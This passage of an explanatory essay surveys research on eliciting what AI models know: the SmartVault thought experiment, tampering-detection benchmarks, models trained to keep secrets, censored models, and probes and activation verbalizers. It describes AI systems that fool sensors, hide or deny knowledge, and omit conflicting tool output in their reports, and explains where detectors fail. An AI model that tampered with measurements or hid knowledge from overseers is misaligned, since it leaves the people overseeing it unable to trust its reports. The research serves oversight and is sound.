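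Debate does better against an honest mistake. Suppose the second model sees the lever correctly but reverses the meaning of its position. Once both models explain themselves, the engineer learns that they agree the lever lies along the pipe and disagree only about what that means. The engineer can settle this from the valve's manual, without seeing the room. Asking either model how confident it is, or taking a vote, would not have revealed where they disagreed.

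Debate doesn't help with a mistake that the models don't dispute, such as the confusion over "left". If the feed is frozen, the engineer could assign one model to argue that the valve is open, but it could only show crops from the old picture, and the software would correctly confirm that they are genuine.

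## The diamond in the vault and the deceived camera

Unlike debaters who have only the frozen picture, a model that runs the pump may also have the flow meter's readings and a record of its own actions, and it could work out from these that the picture is old. The engineer would then only need the model to report this. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report its *latent knowledge*, which is information that it has and uses but doesn't put in its answers.

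### A vault that a model runs

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does:

1. A *predictor*, which is a trained neural network, receives the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
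3. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
4. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best-looking predicted footage.

The search rewards good footage, whether or not the diamond is safe. Some sequence of actions might leave a diamond on the screen after the real one has gone, and nothing in the four steps would lower that sequence's score. This can happen even if no part of the system has the goal of deceiving anyone. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are a sensible precaution, but they don't want the owner's safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the search finds ways to fool them.

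Christiano and colleagues draw hope from the predictor's accuracy. If it correctly predicts that the screen will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its computation must reflect what happened to the camera. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list several signs of it. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. The model in the pump room would meet this condition if something inside it varied with whether the feed was live and helped it predict the next picture.

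### Two reporters with the same training score

To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't provide correct answers for events they don't understand, so the obvious method is to train the reporter on events they do understand. In these examples, a weak AI runs the vault, and everyone can tell when it tampers with a sensor.

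Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage, and reports that.

| Event | Footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
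|---|---|---|---|
| *In training:* nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| *In training:* a robber carries the diamond out | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| *In training:* a robber takes it and leaves an obviously fake picture in front of the camera | A crooked photograph of a diamond | No | No |
| *After training:* the diamond goes, but the footage doesn't change | Diamond | No | Yes |

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $a$ the actions and $v(z)$ the predicted footage. The translator's answer is $T(z)$ and the simulator's is $H(a, v(z))$. They get the same training score if

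$$T(z_i) = H(a_i, v(z_i)) \quad \text{for every training example } i$$

This holds for the three training events in the table. The simulator's answer depends on the diamond only through the footage, so it stops depending on the diamond as soon as the footage does. An owner who gets a "yes" learns only what they would have concluded from the screen.

Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get three wrong because the footage is misleading. The translator gives the true answer each time and matches 997 labels, while the simulator makes the same three mistakes and matches all 1,000. Training would then favour the simulator. Even if people were careful enough to avoid every mistake, the two would only tie.

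The engineer could create the same problem in the pump room. If colleagues label old pictures of the room by looking at the feed, they will label a valve "closed" whenever a frozen picture shows it closed. A model trained on those labels learns to report what the feed shows, even if it has other evidence that the valve is open.

### Labels from someone who knows what happened

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible case in which that training produces a bad reporter. They reject the method if the breaker finds even one such case.

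One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the example. The operator's label can be right where the observers' would be wrong. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the example wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

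The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter detects weakness number 9 and matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. The reporter and the translator differ only when tampering relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's electronics. The training set can't include such an example because a person has to think of every trick in it.

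The builder can try to help people understand more by giving them AI assistants, which might use debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as possible. The breaker replies that training a network on data may take less computation than helping humans understand the same things. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might take far more computation to train. The predictor in the vault example could therefore still use facts that people don't know even with assistance. Debate would not give people those facts, even if the debaters were honest.

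### A preference for simple reporters

Another proposal leaves the labels alone and changes how training chooses between reporters that fit them equally well. It adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{errors on the training questions} + \lambda \times \text{complexity}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much complexity counts. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person interprets footage, including everything the person knows that might bear on the answer. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's state to human words. The builder could even train a separate reporter for the single question about the pedestal. Its dictionary would have very few entries, while a simulator would still need most of the person's knowledge to answer.

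For example, suppose that modelling the person takes 1,000 units of complexity. If the predictor has one internal variable for the diamond's location, the dictionary might take 50 units, so training produces the translator. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, the dictionary has to define "diamond", "pedestal" and "on" in terms of atoms, which might take 5,000 units, so training would produce the simulator. The dictionary can keep getting more complex as the predictor grows, but the complexity of modelling a person doesn't change.

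Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later idea based on the last row of the table. When the diamond disappears, the translator's answer changes but the simulator's stays "yes", so one could reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would think possible given the footage, and describing the one it picks. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but give no information about the diamond.

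### When nothing in the predictor matches "diamond"

The atom-by-atom predictor raises a problem about reference as well as complexity. To answer a question about the diamond, a translator needs a rule that links the word "diamond" to something in the predictor's state. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of a few possible places for the diamond, such as the vault, a robber's bag or another country. The rule searches the points for the diamond and names the place that contains it. The search is easy if the predictor already marks something as the diamond.

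Suppose the predictor represents only atoms. One rule might take "the diamond" to mean any diamond crystal on the pedestal, and another might take it to mean the particular crystal the owner put there. If nobody swaps diamonds in the training examples, both rules fit all of them. If someone then replaces the owner's stone with another real diamond, a reporter using the first rule will answer that the diamond is still there, and one using the second will answer that it is gone. Neither answer is deceptive, because each correctly reports the predictor's state under its own rule. The rules give "the diamond" different referents, much as Quine's rival translations did with "gavagai", but here the difference matters a great deal to the owner.

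Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case with a chair. A model that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no concept of a chair that persists over time. The model should still answer yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, the model should answer no, because the chair now looks the same for a different reason. On this view, a translation has to preserve people's ordinary explanation that the chair looks the same because nobody has touched it.

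The same approach gives some guidance even when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, but the model represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because they caught a virus, the model should say there was miasma, because a virus usually causes the pattern of illness that these people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the model should say there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues treat such cases as fuzzy and would not reject a training method because of them. They want correct answers to plain questions about the world, and call this the "narrow" version of the problem.

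In the pump room, a model that predicts meter readings could represent whether water is passing through the supply pipe without representing the valve's position. If the tank was always full in training, water stopped only when the valve was closed, so translating "closed" as "no water is passing" would always have given the right answer. One day the tank is empty and the valve is open. No water is passing, so the model reports that the supply valve is closed. The mechanic opens the casing, and the tank refills. Asking whether the model was honest would not have revealed the mistake.

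The human simulator also has a problem with reference. Its answers about the diamond follow the image of the diamond, which is a nearer link in the causal chain than the diamond. Verheggen's distance problem was about which link a word refers to, and training on labels from people who see only the screen does not favor the diamond over its image.

### How severe the report's test is

None of these counterexamples shows that a method would fail on a real system. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the model becomes and however it represents the world, so they reject a proposal over any failure that seems possible, even an unlikely one. They set this standard because a method that relies on people keeping up with a model may stop working, with little warning, soon after the model overtakes them. Someone who wants to know about a valve today can accept a lower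 standard.

There are also reasons to expect ordinary cases to be easier. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already models the scene. They don't think a predictor is likely to replace the concept of diamonds with exotic physics, and worry more about messy internal concepts that match no human idea. They were unsure whether the mismatch of concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. A vision-language model trained on people's pictures and captions probably has something close to the human concept of a valve.

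Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. One proposal compares a reporter's answers across many events. If two events are nearly identical but a person could notice the tampering in only one of them, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably a human simulator. A bad reporter might learn to make its answers consistent, but Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from conclusive. They were also hopeful about penalising reporters that do a lot of computation, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work. In 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

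Later research gives some support to the assumption that models know more than they report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that some patterns in their internal activity track whether a statement is true. It proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, telling the model how good each evaluator is, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The breaker's thorough observer seems to be a problem here too, because the model could learn to imitate increasingly careful people, even the most careful of whom sees only the footage.

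### Several measurements of one event

Researchers can ask only whether someone or something has interfered with the sensors, rather than asking for every fact a model knows. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing cases where a model predicts that the diamond will remain from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to remain. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first experiments on this idea in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They used language models that are small and old by current standards.

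Each of their examples describes an event in text or code and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. In the *trusted* examples, every measurement is correct. The *untrusted* examples include *fake positives*, in which all the measurements indicate success but the outcome did not occur. The detector is trained on both kinds, but without the true outcomes of the untrusted ones. In the pump room, the trusted examples might be days when the mechanic was at the valve, and the measurements might come from the camera, the flow meter and a pressure gauge.

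| Set of examples | Desired outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "Diamond" object is still in a list after a short program runs | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really makes a target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version of the text |
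| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten test cases |

Each version of the vault set had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. About 2,000 of the untrusted ones were fake positives, 8,000 were real successes, 7,000 had only negative measurements, and 3,000 had measurements that contradicted each other.

Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, as a counterpart to the vault's predictor. They then compared several ways to turn it into a detector. Most used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's internal activity:

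- *Probing for evidence of tampering* teaches a probe to separate the untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from the trusted ones. The hope is that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.
- *Dirtiness probing* teaches a probe to separate trusted successes from all the apparent successes in the untrusted set. Fake positives may look stranger to the model than real ones.
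- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements were positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted examples. With that information gone, the probe may have to rely on the outcome itself.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model but leaves out the overall verdict on untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, so that the model has less chance to learn that successful tampering counts as success.

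The score is the chance that a detector rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the vault set, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All four methods beat simpler ones, such as training only on the trusted examples, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's starting proposal. Roger and colleagues describe the gap between the four methods and a probe trained on the true outcomes as small in one place and large in another. Exclusion fine-tuning may not work for the intended reason, since a version without one of its two parts scored 0.90.

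The other datasets were harder. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories but was far from perfect. It also beat the simple methods on text properties but fell well short of the probe trained on the true outcomes. No method beat the simple ones on function correctness.

Roger and colleagues give two reasons why tampering may be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general. One is that failed attempts at tampering leave traces. If someone alters only one of two cameras, the recordings contradict each other, whereas if a plan fails without tampering, both recordings usually show the failure. The other is that the diamond's presence makes all the measurements positive when it is there, but something else has to produce that pattern when it is missing, so a model that predicts the pattern may compute it differently in the two cases.

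They call these reasons speculative. The text properties and function correctness datasets lack the traces of failed tampering, and the methods did worse on both, as the first reason would suggest. But the models were also much worse at predicting the measurements in those two datasets, so they may have understood less about the events.

When Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, probing for evidence of tampering stopped working. This failure closely resembles the human simulator. They suggest that the probe had learned to detect whether an overseer would find evidence, not whether tampering had occurred. These two questions have the same answer in every example with contradictory measurements and different answers only when the tampering succeeds. Some versions that trained the whole model instead of a probe still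 scored between 0.90 and 0.95, so the failure was not inevitable.

The sets were fixed in advance, and no AI system had an incentive to produce examples that the detectors would miss. The results therefore apply better to a camera feed that freezes by accident than to a system that benefits from a misleading picture. Even to detect an accidental freeze, the engineer needs a second measurement that can disagree with the camera, and enough cases in which the two did disagree.

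### Test beds with a known secret

Detecting interference does not show whether a model will report a fact it has reason to withhold. Researchers can score an attempt to elicit such a fact only if they know the fact themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore trained models to keep secrets that the researchers had chosen. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never wrote the word. Another gave advice suited to a user of one sex but denied knowing the user's sex. A third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction.

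The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they gave the model that denied knowing the user's sex questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on that. It did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the user's sex. A smaller model, told what kind of secret to look for, then acted as the auditor by reading a conversation and guessing the secret. The researchers measured how much different kinds of help improved its guesses.

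The auditor did best by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. With this or a similar technique, the auditor identified the user's sex and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, even when the model had just received a direct question it was trained to deflect. The secret word was much harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed it, though asking for it in another language helped.

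Tools that read the models' internal activity also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active inside it then. The tools helped more consistently when the model was giving hints or advice, which required the secret. An overseer who wants to find out what a model knows about a valve should therefore give it a task that depends on the valve, not just ask whether it is hiding something.

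An artificial secret can also make a method look better than it is. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model only on conversations related to the models' secrets. The secret then left traces in the models' internal activity in general, which made the tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training.

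*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests Chinese language models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so no secrets had to be planted. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they appear to have the information. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which the researchers collected from a model without this censorship and checked with another.

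Three methods most reliably increased the number of true answers from two Qwen3 models: presenting the question as plain text to continue instead of a chat message, showing the model examples of its own truthful answers on other subjects, and training it on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false answers.

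Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did this almost as well as an uncensored model. An engineer could similarly ask a model to check its report in a separate request. But many people have written about Tiananmen Square, so the censored models may have learned the facts many times over. A model that has only a frozen picture has no better information when it checks its own report.

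Both studies test whether a model will reveal something it can already express in human words, and neither involves a scene. Because "gold" and the name of a protest need no translation, success on these tests is evidence about honesty but provides little evidence about mismatched concepts.

The engineer could check the model's reports on a small test bed. The mechanic opens the supply valve and stays clear of the pump, while the engineer gives the model today's meter readings and yesterday's picture, which shows the valve closed. The engineer then asks two separate questions: whether the valve is closed, and what the flow meter will read over the next minute. Christiano and colleagues consider a model most likely to know its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the consequences of an event it denies. If the model reports that the valve is closed but correctly predicts a steady flow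 through it, the engineer has good reason to think the model has information its report leaves out, or that it means something else by "closed".

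## Reading from a model's internal states what its answer is about

The engineer could look inside the model for what its report leaves out, instead of asking the model. A neural network turns an input into an answer through many layers of calculation, and the intermediate results are its *activations*, which anyone who runs the model can record. The activations behind the answer should depend on the supply valve's lever if the model read the lever, and on the maintenance log if it copied the log.

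### A probe for answers that ignore the picture

A model given an image may still answer as it would have without it. *Mirage Probes* tests whether probes can detect such answers from the model's activations. The researchers trained probes on two openly available models, Ovis2.5 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (32 billion), using questions about radiology images, university subjects and medicine.

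A probe learns from labelled examples, so the researchers asked each question with and without the image and labelled the answers by comparing the two responses:

- If both responses gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same mix of words), the response with the image counted as mirage-like.
- If the model objected to the missing image, its response with the image counted as non-mirage.
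- If the model answered confidently both times but the responses differed, the researchers left the example out. The image might have changed the answer, or the model might have invented something different.

The label is only a proxy for whether the model's answer came from the picture. Suppose the log lists the supply valve as closed, and it is closed. A model may answer "closed" from the log when it has no picture, and answer "closed" again when it has a picture, this time by reading the lever. Its second answer is labeled mirage-like although it came from the lever. Another model may object when the picture is missing but copy the log when it has a picture, and it gets the opposite label. A probe that predicted the labels perfectly would be wrong about both models.

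The simplest probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, for example averaged over the words of the response, and $p$ is the estimated chance that the response is mirage-like. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

If some topics produce more mirages than others, such a probe could succeed just by recognising the topic. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage one, giving a pair with the same image and nearly the same question. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs and of probes trained on all the labelled responses. Guessing would be right half the time in the tests of the pair-trained probes.

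| What the classifier received | Ovis, pairs | Qwen, pairs | Ovis, all | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words of the response | 65% | 52% | 76% | 73% |
| Activations with the image | 72% | 61% | 71% | 59% |
| Change in activations when the image is added | 92% | 77% | 92% | 84% |

After training on pairs, the simple probe beat the words-only classifier by 7 and 9 points, so the activations seem to contain information that the wording does not. The probe did worse than that classifier after training on all the responses. Single components of Qwen's network scored up to 81%, but the researchers chose the best of many components by its test score, which inflates the result.

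The probe in the last row is much more accurate, but it needs a second run without the image. The labels also came from comparing runs with and without the image, so the task may be easier than it looks. An engineer who can do the second run can also just compare the two answers.

The simple probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose one report in five is mirage-like, and the probe is right about 61% of both kinds. The share of flagged reports that are really mirage-like is

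$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.61}{0.2 \times 0.61 + 0.8 \times 0.39} \approx 28\%$$

The probes worked best on the radiology questions, which contain few clues to the answer. The researchers suggest that the model produces some mirages by answering from the text alone and others by forming a false internal image and answering from that. If they are right, withholding the log would stop the model from copying it, but the model might still form an image of a closed valve because most valves in its training pictures were closed. They present this as a hypothesis, since differences between benchmarks could have other causes.

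### Asking a second model about the first one's activations

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. An *activation verbalizer* is a model that describes another model's activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer any question about a set of activations. They use an oracle like this:

1. They give a prompt to the target model, the one they want to examine, and record its activations at one layer.
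2. They write a question for the oracle and put a row of placeholders in front of it, one for each recorded list of activations.
3. While the oracle processes the placeholders, they add the recorded activations to its own.
4. The oracle answers the question in words.

The third step uses the formula

$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $h_i$ is the oracle's own list of activations at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the recorded list. The fraction keeps the proportions of the recorded numbers, and multiplying by $\|h_i\|$ gives them the same overall size as the oracle's own.

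The oracle starts as a copy of the target model and learns from about a million examples with known answers. These cover the target's instructions, facts about a text such as whether a review is positive, and the words just before or after a passage. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The secret word appeared neither in the prompts nor in the target's replies, and the oracle had never trained on a secret-keeping model.

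An oracle's training needs questions whose answers somebody knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a *reconstructor*, which receives only the description, tries to recalculate the activation. Let $h$ be the original, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Their score for a reconstruction is

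$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After learning from ordinary summaries of text, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4, and they later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Like the sender and receiver in the referential game, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to carry most of their information in the ordinary meanings of their words.

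In one of their cases, descriptions helped reveal where an answer came from. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account. The answer was correct but did not depend on the tool's output, like a report about the valve that the model copied from the log.

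The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, a verbalizer given a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

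### Where a description gets its content

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can give a right answer without getting it from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this happens with two earlier methods. One inserts activations into an untrained model, and the other trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

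Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as what a country's currency is. As a control, they gave a model the target's input text and the question, but no activations. When Llama 3.1 was both target and verbalizer, the control and the trained verbalizer were each right 64% of the time, and the untrained verbalizer was right 38% of the time. With Ministral, the control scored 68%, more than either verbalizer. They also reconstructed the input text from the activations and had a model answer from the reconstruction. On most kinds of question, this model did about as well as the trained verbalizer. A good score on these questions therefore shows only that the target's activations preserve the input.

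Next, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, without teaching them to the verbalizer. When the facts matched what one might guess from a person's name, the trained verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. When both the names and the facts were fantasy, every verbalizer scored 0% on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

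Li and colleagues also taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer should then have found none of these facts in the target, but it gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, and the two tests may not be exactly comparable. Still, the verbalizer seems to have described its own knowledge at least as readily as the target's.

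Karvonen and colleagues' results are the best reply to Li and colleagues' tests, because they show that verbalizers can sometimes convey information found only in the activations. Their oracles, which had more varied training than the verbalizers Li and colleagues tested, named a secret word 21% of the time. That is hard to explain unless the oracles used information from the activations. But an engineer who gets a plausible answer can't tell whether it conveys such information.

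Training an oracle for the particular model it will examine might seem the obvious improvement. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make things worse. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. The largest effect was with models that gave hints about their word:

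| Oracle's training | Named the hidden word exactly |
|---|---|
| On the original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| On a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| On a model hiding the same word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble identifying "leaf" but could still find "moon", even in a model that hid both. A probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle even though it was missing from the answer. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that this training had made to the oracle's middle layers, the oracle gave the hidden word a higher probability again.

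A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a word that appears in every training example, because that word never helps it tell one answer from another. If so, an oracle trained only on a model that watches the pump room might learn to leave out whatever is always there. The effect may not be general, since Bersia and Gaintseva used one model and a handful of words, and the effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret.

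### A reconstruction that people can check

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, an overseer can't tell whether it misread the activations or read them correctly and then answered badly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for reading and answering. The first reconstructs the text that produced an activation, without seeing any question. The second answers questions using only that reconstruction, which people can also read.

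The reconstructing model first learned to reproduce short texts word for word, but was less useful than earlier verbalizers. Zhao and colleagues then had it write eight versions of each text. They scored each version on whether it preserved the gist, a detail, and the names and numbers, and trained the model to favor higher-scoring versions. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised scores by up to 17.1 points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. The same judge model supplied the training and test scores, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring habits. The method was still best at identifying what harmful requests were asking for when scored by a different judge.

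On one-sentence summaries of patients, the new method made up a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the earlier methods. It rarely gave the correct name either (3%), so its advantage is that it left names out instead of inventing them. It got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, no better than answering with no information, while the earlier methods got it right at least 99% of the time. Its reconstructions also became much more repetitive.

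All of these results except the probes in *Mirage Probes* concern models that read text, and it is uncertain whether they carry over to images. Li and colleagues object that a verbalizer may only repeat the input, which the overseer of a text model already has. The engineer doesn't have the picture, so even a verbalizer that only repeated the input would be valuable if it were faithful. But the engineer couldn't check its account against the picture, and so couldn't tell whether the target model saw a valve or the verbalizer added it.

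### The same problem one level up

Suppose an oracle answers that the model has registered a closed supply valve. The engineer now has a second statement that can't be checked by looking, since nobody can tell what thousands of activation values represent by inspecting them. The oracle's answer may not depend on the activations, as with Li and colleagues' invented people. It may depend on them and still be false, as with the Korean chronicle. It may also be about the wrong thing, because traces of "closed" in the activations could come from the picture, the log, or the engineer's question about whether the valve is closed.

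Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding a concept inside a model is not enough. If the concepts "valve" and "closed" are active, the model may represent that the valve is closed or that it is not closed. It may also represent this as a fact, a goal or a supposition. If there are two valves, the active concepts alone don't show which one "closed" applies to. Chalmers describes an experiment on a similar problem in text. One probe found names in a model's activations, another found countries, and a third found which name went with which country, as in "Greg lives in Italy". To match valves with positions, the engineer would need something like the third probe.

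Unlike a distant room, recorded activations are fully under the engineer's control. They stay the same, and the engineer can replay, swap or change them. If the oracle describes a closed valve even when it receives activations from a picture of a corridor, its description doesn't depend on what the model saw. Li and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which uses questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently and checks whether the activations move the verbalizer towards the target's answer.

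The engineer has no answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem when they used descriptions to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. Nobody can look up whether a model suspects this, so they compared groups of conversations. The descriptions mentioned a test more often in safety evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This supports the method in general, but it can't confirm any single description.

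### Correlation and use

Judging a description of an internal state to be wrong requires some idea of what the state represents. Chalmers sets out two principles that most theories of representation draw on. According to the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training, so a part of a network that becomes active when the input shows a cat represents cats. According to the *use* principle, a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour treat it as being about. If strengthening a state makes the model talk about cats, that is evidence that the state represents cats. Chalmers reports a common view that neither principle is sufficient alone. Correlation works well for perception but poorly for ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

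The information principle and the use principle can give different results. Inside Bersia and Gaintseva's specialised oracles, some pattern correlated with "leaf" well enough for a probe to identify the word. On the information principle, the pattern represented "leaf". But it rarely led the oracle to answer "leaf", so on the use principle there is much less reason to say so. Probing alone would have suggested that the oracle was working. Bersia and Gaintseva also warn that their probes on the secret-keeping models might have learned to recognise the individual models rather than the words, and the probes on the oracles could have done the same.

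In the pump room, the disagreement can be about what "closed" refers to. Suppose the supply valve's indicator lamp goes out when the valve closes, and one of the model's internal states is high whenever the lamp is off. The model reports "closed" when that state is high.

| Situation | Lamp | Supply valve | State | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closed | Off | Closed | High | Closed |
| Valve open | Lit | Open | Low | Open |
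| Valve open, bulb burnt out | Off | Open | High | Closed |

The state matches the lamp in all three rows, so the information principle favours the lamp, but the use principle favours the valve because the model uses the state to answer questions about the valve. In the last row, if the state represents the lamp, it was correct and the model drew a false conclusion from it, whereas if it represents the valve, the state was wrong. An oracle that described the state as "the supply valve is closed" would be right about how the model uses it, but the engineer would still send the mechanic to an open valve.

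Chalmers also discusses externalism, here the view that what a state represents depends partly on the world outside the system. A live picture of a closed valve and yesterday's frozen picture of it could be identical in every pixel. They would then produce the same activations, so no probe or oracle could tell them apart. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or settling for more cautious descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For the engineer, the cautious description would be "the valve on the left of this picture". The interpreter would still need facts about the room to know which valve that is and when the camera took the picture.

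### Changing the state and watching the answer

Correlation alone doesn't show that a state contributes to the answer. Researchers test this by *intervention*: they change the state directly and check whether the output changes as predicted. Chalmers describes a network that had learned the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square to that for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. This showed that the network used the pattern as a record of the board.

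Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and a description of its activations suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, and passed both descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta$ between the two results to the model's activations:

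$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model then ended on the new rhyme about half the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit that contains "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

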